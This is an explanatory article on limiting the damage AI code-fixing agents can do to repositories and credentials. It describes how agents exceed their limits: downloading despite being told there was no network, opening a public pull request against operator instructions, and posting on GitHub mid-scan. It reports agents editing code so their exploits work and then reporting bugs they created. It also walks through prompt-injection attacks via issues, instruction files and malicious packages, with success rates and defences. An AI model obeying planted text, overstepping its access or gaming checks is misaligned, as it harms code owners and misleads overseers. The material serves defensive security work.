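# Limiting the damage an AI code-fixing tool can do to repositories and credentials

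## What does an AI code-fixing pipeline do, and what access does each stage need?

An AI code-fixing pipeline searches source code for security flaws, confirms that they are real, writes fixes and sends them to the code's owners. Language models do most of the searching and writing. Ordinary software around them, called the harness, starts the models, passes data between stages and limits what each stage can access.

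Older security scanners mostly needed permission to read. A tool that repairs code must also be able to change it, which adds new risks. A bad fix can break a product, and an attacker who takes over the tool can use its access to make other changes. A component's blast radius is everything it could read, change or disable if it failed or someone took it over. The blast radius varies widely along a pipeline because the stages need different access.

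### The backlog behind the automation

Language models have made software flaws easy to find, but repair has not kept up. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to its Claude Mythos models to organisations that secure critical software. The programme found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thinks the true total is much higher.

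Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code*, a guide from May 2026, reports that the company had disclosed 1,596 flaws found by its own scanning of open-source software, and that 97 of them had been patched. By 2 November, Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard listed 5,087 disclosed flaws, 629 of them patched. The patched share doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of open flaws roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. These figures probably overstate how far repairs lag behind disclosures, because Anthropic counts only the patches it knows of and maintainers have had little time to fix the most recently reported flaws.

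Companies are slow to fix even the flaws that attackers already use. Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report puts the median time to fully remediate such a flaw at 43 days, up from 32 in 2025, and finds that 31% of breaches now begin with the exploitation of a vulnerability. GitLab (2026) cites these figures in a post promoting its own repair tools. Writing the fix takes up only part of the 43 days, because teams also have to work out where the flawed code runs, test the change, get approval and roll it out. An agent that writes a patch in seconds doesn't speed up that other work, so vendors are now automating the later steps too, which requires more access.

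### One flaw, from discovery to merge

Suppose a program opens files that users upload and uses a length written inside each file without checking it. A malformed file then makes the program read past the memory it set aside. The program's source code is in a repository, which stores every version of the project's files.

Anthropic published its guide with a reference harness, a working example for other teams to adapt. The harness has seven stages: build, recon, find, verify, dedupe, report and patch.

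The build stage compiles one exact version of the program's source code inside a sandbox, an environment cut off from the company's other systems. Anthropic advises giving the sandbox a network connection only during this setup, to download the outside packages the program depends on. The operator then saves a snapshot and removes network access, except for outgoing traffic to the model.

In recon, an agent reads the code and splits it into areas so that later agents do not all find the same shallow bugs. It can use a threat model, a document that records who might attack the program and which inputs its owners trust. In this example, the threat model would mark the upload function as open to strangers.

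Agents in the find stage then search each area in parallel. Where the sandbox allows it, they also build a proof of concept that demonstrates the flaw, such as a file that crashes the upload function. To do that, an agent has to compile and run code, including code it has just written. Running code makes the findings more accurate. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), which describes the internet company's own pipeline, attributes the pipeline's biggest jump in quality to a sandbox where the finding agents could crash programs.

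A separate agent verifies each finding in a fresh container. It receives only the code and the finding or its proof of concept, without the first agent's reasoning, and is told to prove the finding wrong. Among the teams that Anthropic worked with, adding such a verifier roughly halved the rate of findings that no attacker could exploit, and requiring the verifier to produce a working proof of concept brought false alarms close to zero. Anthropic gives no counts for either claim.

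The dedupe stage merges reports that share a cause. The find stage may report a flaw twice if two pages of the program both pass files to the faulty function. A simple rule catches the obvious duplicates (same file, same category, lines within ten of each other), and a model judges the rest. The report stage writes up the remaining flaws and assigns each a severity based on who can reach it and what preconditions it has. On the scale Anthropic suggests as a starting point, a flaw that any stranger can trigger remotely, with no preconditions, is critical or high.

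In the final patch stage, an agent edits the function so that it checks the length, adds a test that fails without the edit and passes with it, and runs the crashing file again. The result is a diff, a text file that lists the lines to remove and add. Nothing outside the sandbox has changed yet.

To get the diff into the product, a person or a program pushes it to the repository as a branch, a parallel version of the code that leaves the main version unchanged. Pushing requires a token, a string of characters that proves to the repository's host that the holder may make changes. The next step is a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. Opening one usually starts the project's CI/CD, the automation that builds, tests and deploys code when a repository changes. The machine that runs these jobs is called the runner. If the checks pass and a reviewer approves, someone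 merges the branch. Users get the fix when the company deploys it.

Every agent in the pipeline reads text that other people wrote, such as code comments, documentation, and bug reports. An attacker can plant instructions in that text and get the agent to follow them, a technique known as prompt injection. How much the attacker gains depends on what that agent can access.

### Visa's pipeline

Visa, the payments company, built a comparable system during Project Glasswing and released it as open source in June 2026 under the name Visa Vulnerability Agentic Harness, or VVAH. Visa's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a white paper, divides it into nine stages:

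- S1 to S3 map the code and its exposure to attack, model the threats in their business context, and plan the hunt.
- S4 runs several independent lines of reasoning on each target and keeps a finding only if enough of them converge. S5 applies policy rules, such as a minimum severity, before the pipeline spends its budget on verification. S6 challenges whatever is left and traces complete attack paths.
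- S7 removes duplicates and adjusts severity to the business. S8 writes up each finding, and S9 uploads the results to Visa's internal systems, which feed them into the company's change and deployment pipelines.

The nine stages do much the same work as Anthropic's harness does from recon to report. The main addition is S5, which filters findings by explicit rules so that an auditor can later trace why the pipeline dropped one.

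None of the nine repairs anything. In the white paper, separate remediation agents take the finished findings, write corrections and help test and deploy them, while validation agents replay the attack to confirm that it now fails. Visa (2026) announced on 27 August that the latest release of VVAH extended the workflow to remediation and validation. The open-source code may have had both earlier, since Open Source For You's *Visa Open Sources AI Security Harness After Mythos Test* (2026) described four phases and eleven stages in July, including remediation and fix validation. In July, VVAH could search for flaws with models from several makers, but automated fixing worked only with Anthropic's models because it relied on their ability to edit files. The August release made the choice of model configurable.

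### What each stage needs

The table shows the minimum access each stage of Anthropic's harness needs. The last row is the submission step, which follows the seven stages. The table leaves out the model credential, which every stage that calls a model needs in some form.

| Stage | Reads code | Executes code | Writes files | Pushes to a repository | Holds a secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Yes | Yes: build scripts and existing tests | Yes, inside the sandbox | No | Only to fetch private code or packages, and only during setup |
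| Recon | Yes | No | Notes | No | No |
| Find | Yes | Yes: the program and proofs of concept | Test inputs and scratch files | No | No |
| Verify | Yes | Yes, in a fresh container | Scratch files | No | No |
| Dedupe | Where the findings alone do not settle it | Rarely | A merged list | No | No |
| Report | Yes | No | The report | No | Only if it files into a tracker or internal system |
| Patch | Yes | Yes: build, tests, proof of concept | Yes: the source code itself | No | No |
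| Submit | The finished diff | Not directly, but it can start CI/CD | No | Yes | Yes: a repository token |

Four of the seven stages routinely execute code, but none of those four needs to push anything, and none needs a secret after setup. Anthropic says the agent should never be able to access credentials. The submission step needs a token but not a language model, since a short conventional program can push a finished diff and open a pull request. Products often have one agent both write the patch and submit it, so that agent reads untrusted text, runs code, edits source files and holds a write token all at once. The term "fixing stage" covers patch and submission, whether or not one agent does both.

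Write access also matters before the patch stage. Cloudflare found that its agents would edit the source code to make their exploits work and then report the bugs they had created. The company now requires every proof of concept to run against the original code.

Working systems also grant more than the minimum access, sometimes for good reason. A triage agent at Cloudflare changes no code, but it reads a lot of confidential material, searching the company's wiki, ticket system, repositories and configuration to judge whether a flaw matters in production. Visa's S9 needs some write access to internal systems to upload findings. In other cases the extra access is an oversight. One team told Anthropic that an agent had replied to a GitHub issue in the middle of a scan. A scan doesn't require posting in public, so the agent was using access that nobody had meant it to use.

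### From patch file to production

"Fixing" code can mean five different acts, each requiring more access than the last. Writing a patch file changes nothing outside the sandbox. Pushing a branch puts the change into the repository and requires a token with write access. Opening a pull request requires permission to create one, and it prompts other people and automated systems to act on the change. Merging changes the main version, which everyone else builds from. Deploying releases the change to users and requires credentials for production systems. Many companies deploy automatically whenever the main version changes, so anyone who can merge there can in effect deploy.

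The most cautious products produce a patch but don't apply it. Anthropic's *Claude Security* plugin runs on the developer's own machine and produces patches that the developer can choose to apply. Chainguard, a software-security company, has its staff review each fix before the customer receives it. According to Help Net Security's *Chainguard Harness uses frontier AI to test running applications for vulnerabilities* (2026), the service connects to the customer's repository through a GitHub app, but the small virtual machine that runs the application under test has no network access and contains no credentials. The permission to access the repository is therefore kept off the machine used for testing.

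Other tools go as far as creating a branch. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security* page, the hosted version of the same Anthropic product can access only the repository the customer invites it into, and it creates a branch ready for a pull request. Cloudflare's fixing agent applies the patch and runs the affected tests, but it never merges, and a person has to review the branch.

GitHub's and GitLab's agents open pull requests but don't merge them. In Help Net Security's interview *GitHub Agentic Autofix*, GitHub's Marcelo Oliveira says that the agent reruns GitHub's detection tools and the project's tests on its own, and that customers decide what to merge. Asked about an agent that opens 2,000 pull requests overnight, he said that GitHub groups the fixes into campaigns and the customer sets the pace, which suggests that human review is the scarce resource. GitLab's agent, Duo, writes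 a fix, runs it through the project's pipeline and presents everything in a merge request, GitLab's name for a pull request. The software company Harness also requires human review before anyone merges its agents' pull requests, according to Channel Insider's *Harness Unveils AI Agents to Move Vulnerabilities From Detection to Deployment*.

By the time a developer opens Duo's merge request, GitLab's pipeline has already built and tested the agent's code. Human approval at the merge therefore protects the main version of the code, but not the runner or any secrets on it, which have already been exposed to the change. The point at which a person must approve the agent's work could also change, because GitLab says that its agents will earn more autonomy as the controls at each stage prove reliable.

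Visa's internal system reaches furthest, with remediation agents that support testing and deployment through the company's release pipeline. Visa says agents that touch production have "read-only or tightly bounded write scopes." It is not entirely clear how much people decide along the way. The white paper requires human sign-off for high-risk changes, so other changes may pass without it. But in *Visa Releases Its AI-Powered Cyber Defense System to Open Source*, Taneja and Kumaraswamy (2026) write that security and engineering teams review findings and decide how to fix them before any change advances, and that agents then validate the fixes autonomously. On either reading, people may approve the plan for a repair without inspecting every line of the code.

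Bots were opening pull requests long before any of these products existed. Dependency-update bots such as Dependabot and Renovate check a project's outside packages against the available versions. If a newer or safer version exists, the bot changes the version number and opens a pull request. It needs much the same token as a fixing agent and usually stops at the same point. But it follows fixed rules, seldom edits anything beyond the project's lists of packages, and relies on corrections written by the packages' maintainers. A sentence hidden in a code comment cannot redirect such a bot, because no model reads the comment. The bot also cannot repair a flaw in a company's own code, such as the one in the upload function above.

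These bots are risky because a new package version may be malicious. Some teams still let them merge small updates without review once the tests pass. That arrangement relies on the bot being able to edit very little. A fixing agent, however, can rewrite any file it has write access to, which includes the tests meant to check its work unless something prevents it.

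## Why is the fixing stage usually the most dangerous one?

The fixing stage is arguably the most dangerous part of a pipeline because it usually both runs strangers' code and holds a token that can change a repository.

### How the access adds up

To fix the upload function, an agent has to read the function, the code that calls it, the comments, the bug report and perhaps some third-party packages. It cannot reliably tell which of these an attacker has written or altered. In *Demystifying AI Exploits*, a guide from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, Czarniak (2026) therefore advises companies to treat even their own codebase as untrusted input.

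The fixing agent usually runs the code too, because an untested patch is of little use. Testing a patch properly means repeating much of the pipeline. According to the README of Anthropic's *Defending Code Reference Harness* (2026), a separate grader agent rebuilds and retests the patched program, and a new find agent then tries to get around the fix. So the fixing stage has the risks of the find stage even before it pushes anything.

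The fixing stage also needs write access to commit its code and open a pull request, as Czarniak notes. Even if a small conventional program holds the token instead of the agent, that program still pushes the code the agent wrote.

A push can trigger actions that the agent could not take itself. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026), a Microsoft preprint, calls this privilege amplification. The agent may work in a tight sandbox, but the CI/CD job it triggers runs on another machine, often with production credentials, a network connection and permission to deploy. If the agent has changed a build script or a test, the runner executes that change with its own full access, even though the agent never left the sandbox.

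Goel traces much of the danger to ambient authority, meaning credentials, network connections and system privileges that a program inherits because they are present where it runs. An agent that repairs a length check doesn't need the cloud keys in its container, but any command it runs can read them. In Goel's informal model, an agent consists of a language model, its tools, an environment and a set of privileges. The risk comes from any privileges beyond the minimum the task requires.

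A bad change also lasts. When a find agent goes wrong inside a disposable container, destroying the container removes most of what it did. A merged change stays in the repository after the container, the token and the agent are gone. It goes into every later build, and other programs that import the code pick it up when they next update. The company can revert the change once someone notices it, but by then the change may have run on customers' machines, and reverting it won't recover a password it has already sent to an attacker.

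Damage can be prevented at several points. If the runner has no secrets and a careful reviewer reads every change before the merge, a bad patch may never get further than a branch. The fixing stage is usually the most dangerous because of what it makes possible, which is little evidence of how often things go wrong.

### Wrong patches, hijacked agents and overreach

Three quite different failures can start in the fixing stage, and a limit that contains one of them may do nothing about another.

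The most ordinary danger is a wrong patch, where the agent attempts the right task but makes a mistake. One team told Anthropic that its most common bad patches were too restrictive, because they closed the flaw but also cut connections the service needed. In the upload example, such a patch might reject every large file, including those customers have good reason to send. Cloudflare warns that a model left to patch freely will fix a security bug while breaking an unrelated feature or adding dozens of new bugs. Models can also fix too little. Czarniak describes how a specific warning can focus a model on one local error, so that it misses a larger flaw in the same file.

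A short-lived token for a single repository doesn't stop an agent from pushing a wrong patch, because the agent is pushing to the repository it is supposed to change. Tests and reviewers have to catch the mistake. If they miss it, the company needs to undo the change quickly, so Czarniak recommends automated rollbacks for model-written code, even when a person has reviewed it.

A hijacked agent follows an attacker's instructions using its own valid credentials. Tests are a weaker defence against this, since an attacker can write a back door that breaks no feature and passes every check. The agent's access at the time of the hijacking matters much more. Czarniak recommends short-lived tokens that work only for the repository and branch under review, so that an attacker who takes over the agent's container cannot move on to the company's other codebases.

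Agents also exceed their task when no attacker is involved. One team that Anthropic worked with told a model in its prompt that it had no network access, but the model found that it could download from GitHub. The team needed to block network access in the sandbox settings.

OpenAI had a more serious case with a model trained for long-running tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the persistence of such models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw failures that its existing evaluations had missed, and it paused access until it had built new evaluations and monitoring. The blogger thezvi quotes an example in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. OpenAI's staff had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the project's instructions asked for a pull request. The model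 opened one on a public GitHub repository, although its sandbox should have blocked outside access.

Nobody had planted that request; it came from the project's ordinary instructions, which conflicted with the operator's. A fixing agent will regularly run into the same conflict, because many repositories contain a file that explains how to submit changes.

Goel tested overreach in a small experiment. The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, had tools to read files, write files, run shell commands, send web requests and start a pipeline. In one scenario the task required only reading and writing files, but the agent used the shell in four of ten runs. No secrets leaked in any of them. When Goel restricted the agent to an allowlist of tools, the overreach stopped, and the agent completed the task in six runs instead of seven. Ten runs are too few to estimate how often agents overreach, and using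 a shell unnecessarily is a mild example of it.

In the same experiment, when a file in the repository contained planted instructions, the agent followed them in nine of ten runs. Filtering the content reduced that to five. Removing a tool the agent doesn't need is simple, but separating an attacker's text from text that belongs to the task is much harder. A team therefore can't count on filtering and has to restrict what a hijacked agent could do.

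Cloudflare's agents can ask for more access through a shared wishlist. When an agent lacks something, such as a virtual machine or a production configuration file, it writes a request to the list, and the harness reruns the task once a person has supplied what was missing. Agents have written to the list 25,472 times across 128 repositories, or about 200 times per repository, which suggests how often they will ask for more than a team's limits allow. Granting a request can also increase the damage an agent can do, and Cloudflare says that some changes, such as rebuilding a container, can happen without a person.

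### Measuring the blast radius

The table lists the five parts of a fixing stage's blast radius, with the minimum the upload fix would need for each if a separate program held the token.

| What to count | Minimum for the upload fix |
|---|---|
| Repositories that the token can change | The one that contains the function |
| Actions that the token permits | Pushing a branch and opening a pull request |
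| Secrets that the agent, or code it runs, can read | None |
| Systems that build, deploy or import the code | The project's CI/CD and every program that uses the function |
| Time until someone revokes the access or it expires | Long enough to submit one patch |

It is easy to undercount the secrets an agent can access. Goel points out that a failed CI/CD job can print an API key, which works like a password for an online service, into a log the agent can read. The count should include that key even though the agent never held it.

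Repositories and time are the easiest parts to put a number on. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a company gives its fixing agent a token that can write to 300 repositories and lasts 90 days. Ninety days contain 2,160 hours, so the exposure is:

300 repositories × 2,160 hours = 648,000 repository-hours

A token that can write to one repository for one hour exposes one repository-hour. Either token can submit the fix to the upload function.

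The expiry date sets the worst case. If someone notices a takeover and revokes the broad token after two days, the exposure is 300 repositories × 48 hours, or 14,400 repository-hours. Faster detection also reduces the blast radius, but a company can't know in advance how quickly it will notice a takeover.

The figure of 648,000 overstates how much more dangerous the broad token is than the narrow one, partly because harm doesn't build up evenly over time. A hijacked agent could push to all 300 repositories within minutes, and the rest of the token's 90 days would hardly matter. A long lifetime matters most when an attacker copies a token and uses it weeks later.

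Repositories also differ in importance. A shared library and a repository of meeting notes each count as one repository, but a bad change to the library can reach all 200 services that import it, while a bad change to the notes may reach none. Cloudflare already maps the dependencies between its repositories, and its agents use the map to check whether an attacker could reach a flaw in shared code through the programs that use it. A company could use the same kind of map to see how far a bad patch would spread.

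Repository-hours also don't account for who can direct the agent. Goel notes that a company-wide agent may let employees obtain things their own permissions would not allow. If any developer can assign work to the fixing agent, then every developer, and anyone who steals a developer's account, can indirectly use the agent's access to 300 repositories.

The largest omission is the probability of failure. Suppose that an agent with the broad token fails once in 1,000 runs and affects all 300 repositories, while an agent with the narrow token fails once in 10 runs and affects one. The expected damage per run is 0.3 repositories for the broad token and 0.1 for the narrow one, so the broad token is three times worse even though its agent is a hundred times less likely to fail. With 50 repositories instead of 300, the broad token's expected damage would fall to 0.05, and the narrow token would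 be worse.

Nobody seems to have good estimates of those probabilities for real fixing agents. Goel says the experiment's rates apply only to its own setup. But a team can count repositories, permissions and hours without knowing how likely a failure is, and it can reduce all three before it has seen a failure.

### One mistake in many repositories

Some products are designed to make many changes at once. Legit Security, which sells software-security tools, has launched agents that open pull requests "across every affected repo in parallel," according to Help Net Security's *Legit Security brings agentic AI to AppSec remediation and risk reduction*. This is useful because developers reuse code, so the same flaw can exist in dozens of services, and fixing only one leaves the others vulnerable. Legit also says its agents run tests and confirm each fix before they open the pull request.

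Suppose 40 services each contain a copy of the same upload function. The agent wrongly concludes from one of them that no legitimate file exceeds ten megabytes, and it writes that limit into 40 patches. If 40 engineers had each written a fix, some would probably have made mistakes, but they would be unlikely to all make the same one on the same day. Each service's tests may pass because they use only small files. Reviewers may also be less careful than usual, since each can see that other teams have approved an identical change.

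Separate credentials would solve only part of this. A harness could run 40 jobs, each with a short-lived token for one repository, so that an attacker who hijacked one job could not change the other 39 services. The mistaken size limit would still reach all 40, because every job would make the same change in a repository it was allowed to modify. To contain the mistake, the company has to release the fix to a few services first and wait before releasing it to the rest.

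Cloudflare does something similar with the patches for a single repository. In its benchmark for a typical repository of about 30,000 lines, the fixing agent works through 80 bugs in less than seven hours, at an average of five minutes each. But the company says it can't put 80 patches into production at once without breaking things. It fast-tracks roughly the ten most serious for human review and gets them into production within five days, then releases the rest over 15 to 20 days. The slower release reduces the risk of breaking things but leaves known flaws open for longer.

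Some products also let customers have repairs start without a person's decision. AWS Security Agent customers can enable automatic code remediation, which begins as soon as the product confirms a finding. A verification mistake can then lead directly to a code change. Customers choose which repositories the agent may repair, and a short list limits how many repositories such mistakes can affect.

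### When running code is the greater risk

Visa's and Anthropic's harnesses both provide reasons to doubt that write access is the main danger.

A tool can expose credentials even if it can't change code. Visa added remediation to VVAH only after the open-source release in June, according to Taneja and Kumaraswamy. But Visa had already warned in the project's June README that an untrusted repository could expose the credentials of the machine running the harness.

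Crowdfund Insider's *Visa’s Open-Source Digital Security Tool Now Patches and Validates Attack Paths* reports that operators of the tool's newer version can limit a run to detection if they don't want automated edits. This setting prevents bad patches but doesn't by itself protect the host's credentials.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction. Its harness includes a patch command whose safeguards depend on whether it executes the target's code. The command only reads and writes files when it works from the findings of a static scan, which doesn't build or run anything. Anthropic considers this safe without a sandbox as long as a person approves each action. When the command works from the autonomous pipeline's findings, it also runs the target's code, so by default it won't start outside gVisor, a sandbox that sits between a program and the operating system.

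Human approval also explains part of the difference. Anthropic's rule that no sandbox is necessary if a person approves each step also applies to a command that edits the harness itself and runs validation commands. A person can judge a proposed edit or a short command by reading it, but to know what "run the test suite" will do, they would have to read the entire test suite and everything it calls.

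Anthropic's rule covers a narrow kind of writing, though. The supervised command saves candidate patches to a folder on the developer's machine, without pushing anything or starting a CI/CD job. A patch may well be wrong, especially since a static scan produces more false alarms, but it can't harm anyone until a person decides to use it. The README gives no reason to think that an unsupervised agent with a write token would be equally safe.

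A company can also remove much of the risk of running code without making the tool less useful. In another of Goel's scenarios, secrets sat in the agent's environment while it ran commands, and they leaked in all ten runs. After Goel removed them, none leaked, and the agent still completed every task. The result comes from one model and a synthetic task, but it fits the access table for Anthropic's harness, in which no stage that runs code needs a secret after setup. Write access is harder to remove because a tool that fixes code has to deliver the fix somehow.

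Adding one layer of isolation can require weakening another. Cloudflare's find stage, which never pushes code, has agents crash programs inside a sandbox. If the whole harness runs in a Docker container, the operator must turn off two of the container's security restrictions before the sandbox will start.

Running code is therefore the greater risk when it happens on a machine that holds something valuable, such as a developer's laptop with cloud keys or a shared runner that keeps deployment secrets between jobs. An attacker's code can steal those credentials as soon as it runs, before there is any patch to review, so the risk is about the same whether the agent is searching for flaws or fixing them.

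Once the sandbox has no secrets and no open network connection, writing a fix is riskier than running the code under test, because that code has little to steal and the patch is the main thing that leaves the sandbox. The risk grows if a push starts jobs on a privileged runner, if changes merge without careful review, or if many other programs import the code as a library. Companies that have isolated their agents well already have such a sandbox, so the fixing stage usually deserves the strictest limits.

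Many products run the code under test in the same container that stores the agent's credentials. If an agent tests an upload function in a container that holds its token for 300 repositories, the code under test can read the token and send it to an attacker, who can then push changes to those repositories without using the agent.

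## How can the code under repair take control of the agent?

An attacker can gain a fixing agent's access in two ways. They can write text that the model takes as an instruction, or they can get the agent's machine to run their code, which can then use the agent's access without involving the model. Both attacks start with material the agent has to handle to do its job, so a company can't simply block that material.

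### Text that the model takes as instructions

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single text. When an agent repairs an upload function, that text includes the operator's request, the comments in the code and the bug report, and the model has to work out which sentences are instructions. The harness can label some of the text as untrusted, but the model has to interpret that label too.

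On a public repository, any stranger can usually open an issue, post a comment or propose a change, and so put malicious instructions where the agent may read them. Documentation, descriptions of outside packages and scanner reports are less obvious sources of such instructions. Scanner reports look trustworthy because they come from the company's own tools, but they often quote code, file names and error messages that somebody else wrote.

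Instruction files carry the most authority. Many coding agents look in the repository for a file with a fixed name (CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code, AGENTS.md for OpenAI's Codex, GEMINI.md for Google's Gemini CLI) and treat its contents as standing instructions from the project's owner. If a stranger's pull request adds such a file and the agent works on that version of the code, the agent treats the stranger's text as the owner's instructions.

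Planted text can also do harm through a model that has no dangerous tools. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in OpenAI's Codex repository in which a model chose labels for each new issue and an ordinary script applied whatever the model chose. Whoever wrote the issue could influence the model's answer and, through it, the script. The stages of a repair pipeline pass results along in much the same way. Planted text could cause a find agent that can't push anything to report a flaw that doesn't exist, and the patch agent would then change working code to remove it.

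### Code that runs during the repair

To test a patch, the agent installs the packages the project depends on, builds the program and runs its tests. Each of these steps runs code that other people wrote. Suppose the upload function relies on an image library, and an attacker has added a malicious script to the library's latest version. When the agent installs the library, as it should, the package manager runs the script. Unless the script is isolated from the agent, it has the same access as the agent.

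The model made no mistake here. Even a model that could detect every planted instruction would have installed the library, because the attack used none and the script was never in the model's input.

In June 2026, Mozilla's 0DIN team showed that an attacker can use a coding agent to take over a machine without putting the malicious command in the repository. In *Clone this repo and I own your machine*, a user asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The agent read the setup notes, hit a routine error and ran the fix that the notes recommended. The fix fetched a command from an internet address record that the attacker controlled and executed it, which gave the attacker remote control of the machine. Every file in the repository looked harmless, so reviewers and scanners had little to find. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers describing the attack as "three indirection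 steps away from anything Claude Code actually evaluated."

According to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026), the attack gave the attacker the developer's own rights, which could expose source code, browser sessions and cloud credentials. This was a demonstration on a general coding agent, and 0DIN didn't report any victims. There is a limit to how wary a fixing agent can be of setup notes, because an agent that refused to follow a project's build instructions would rarely get as far as testing a patch.

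### What GitInject tested

Most experiments on prompt injection simulate the agent's tools. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran their attacks on GitHub itself, creating a real repository for each test and deleting it afterwards. They tested five workflows, which are the files that tell GitHub what to run and when. Two used Claude Code, one to review pull requests and one to sort incoming issues. The other three used Codex, Gemini and Cline, an open-source coding agent. An outsider's contribution started each workflow without a maintainer's approval.

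Four of the workflows used the vendors' published settings. The researchers changed the Gemini workflow's trigger to one that gives outside pull requests access to the repository's secrets. Google documents this option with a security warning.

The eleven attacks had four kinds of goal. Some tried to steal a credential, usually by getting the agent to post it in a public comment. Others tried to make a reviewing agent overlook a flaw, to list the owner's private repositories, or to run up the owner's bill for the model. Of 23 pairings of an attack with a workflow, 15 succeeded against at least one model:

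- Stealing a credential worked in five of ten pairings.
- Making the reviewer miss a flaw worked in five of six.
- Listing private repositories worked in one of three.
- Running up the bill worked in all four.

In one attack on a reviewer's judgement, a pull request added a security module that compared secret tokens in an unsafe way, along with an instruction file stating that a separate team reviewed such comparisons. Claude left the flaw out of its review, but found it when the instruction file was absent. No credential leaked and the agent ran no unusual command, so a log of its actions would have shown an ordinary review.

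The success of the attacks depended heavily on how the text reached the model. The table shows how many attacks worked on each model, excluding the Cline workflow and the attack on the owner's bill.

| Model | Text in a pull request or issue | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
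| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted everything in the first column, but seven followed the instruction files. One attack failed in all five runs when the text was in the pull request's description and succeeded in all five when the same text was in GEMINI.md.

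The researchers also tried two of the instruction-file attacks with Claude Code on GitLab and Hugging Face, and both worked. On Hugging Face, a request for the token in the pull request's description also worked in all five runs, although it had failed on the other two platforms. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate a contributor's text from the owner's instructions, but they didn't confirm it.

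They also checked whether simulations would have predicted their results. Of the 69 attack methods they could compare, 14 worked on GitHub. AgentDojo caught four of those 14, and the other two simulators they tried caught none. The simulators had no copy of the token that GitHub's standard download step leaves on the disk, for instance, so an agent that looked for it found nothing. A team that tests its fixing agent only in a simulator could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent is safe.

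#### Defences and limits

The researchers then tested several defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests, and used five ordinary review tasks to see how each defence affected normal work.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't leave the repository token on disk | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the agent's tools, including the shell | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
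| Delete Markdown files before the agent starts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Accept only trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| The first three defences together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| The first three plus trusted authors | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

The first defence is to set `persist-credentials: false` in GitHub's download step, which had no downside in these tests. Accepting only trusted authors stopped every attack because every attack in the set came from an outsider. It would not stop an attack through an instruction file that someone had already merged, and a project that relies on outside contributors would lose the automatic service for them.

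A fixing agent can't use all of these defences as easily as a reviewer can, because it usually needs a shell to build the program and run the tests. Deleting Markdown files covers only the format that the researchers tested, and they note that Gemini CLI can load custom commands from another type of file. A hijacked agent that can't merge can still leak a token or mislead the person who decides whether to merge.

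The researchers ran each pairing only five times. By their calculation, an attack that failed all five times could still succeed up to 43% of the time, and one that succeeded all five times could have a true success rate as low as 57%. They told the affected providers about the flaws before publishing, so some of the attacks may no longer work. But they tried only eleven attacks, and a workflow that withstood those may still be vulnerable to others.

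### How many workflows are exposed

Wang and colleagues collected 13,392 GitHub workflows that call a model or an agent and built a program to trace whether an outsider's text can reach the model and then influence something important. The program flagged 519 workflows. The researchers read each one and judged 496 exploitable, just under 4% of those collected.

In 429 of the 496 cases, the text came from the title or body of an issue, which almost anyone can write on a public repository. Only 103 cases involved planted text reaching an agent with its own tools. In 419, the danger came from a script that acted on the model's answer, and 26 cases had both problems. Most of the 496 cases therefore do not involve a hijacked agent in the usual sense, and many involve modest powers such as labelling issues or posting comments.

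The researchers confirmed these cases by reading the workflows, without breaking into anyone's repository. Some attacks may fail in practice because a secret is missing or the model refuses. A manual check of 400 alerts that only other tools had raised found 13 cases the program had missed.

Of the 496 cases, 343 were new, and the other 153 had already been reported but not fixed. Wang and colleagues prioritized 187 of the new cases, but 102 of those were in repositories that offered no private way to report a flaw. They formally reported the remaining 85. By publication, they had received 26 replies, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in its issue labeller, and Google fixed an example workflow that it had published for others to copy.

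*Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger count of 4,174 GitHub workflows that an attacker could hijack, using a tool that generates attack text for a particular workflow and refines it. The two counts measure different things. Wang and colleagues count a workflow only if an outsider can reach the model without an effective access check. Fendley and colleagues also consider attacks in which a trusted person starts the agent after an outsider has planted the text.

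That second situation is probably closer to how companies use fixing agents. A developer reads an issue, decides it is genuine and assigns it to the agent. This approval helps only if the agent receives exactly what the developer saw. The agent may read the raw text, including comments that are hidden on the formatted page the developer sees. An attacker may also be able to edit the issue after the developer approves it and before the agent reads it.

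### The flaw in Claude Code's GitHub Action

Anthropic publishes the Claude Code GitHub Action, a ready-made component that runs Claude Code inside a project's workflows. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes how a stranger could have used it to take over repositories, including Anthropic's own. RyotaK, who works for the Japanese security company GMO Flatt Security, reported the flaw to Anthropic on 12 January 2026.

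The cause was a gap in the check on who may start the agent. By default, the check required people to have write access to the repository, but it let through any GitHub App, a type of automated account. Anyone can register an app and use it to open an issue on any public repository, but Anthropic's developers had apparently assumed that a repository's administrators install such apps. Only one of the action's two modes also checked that a human had started the run.

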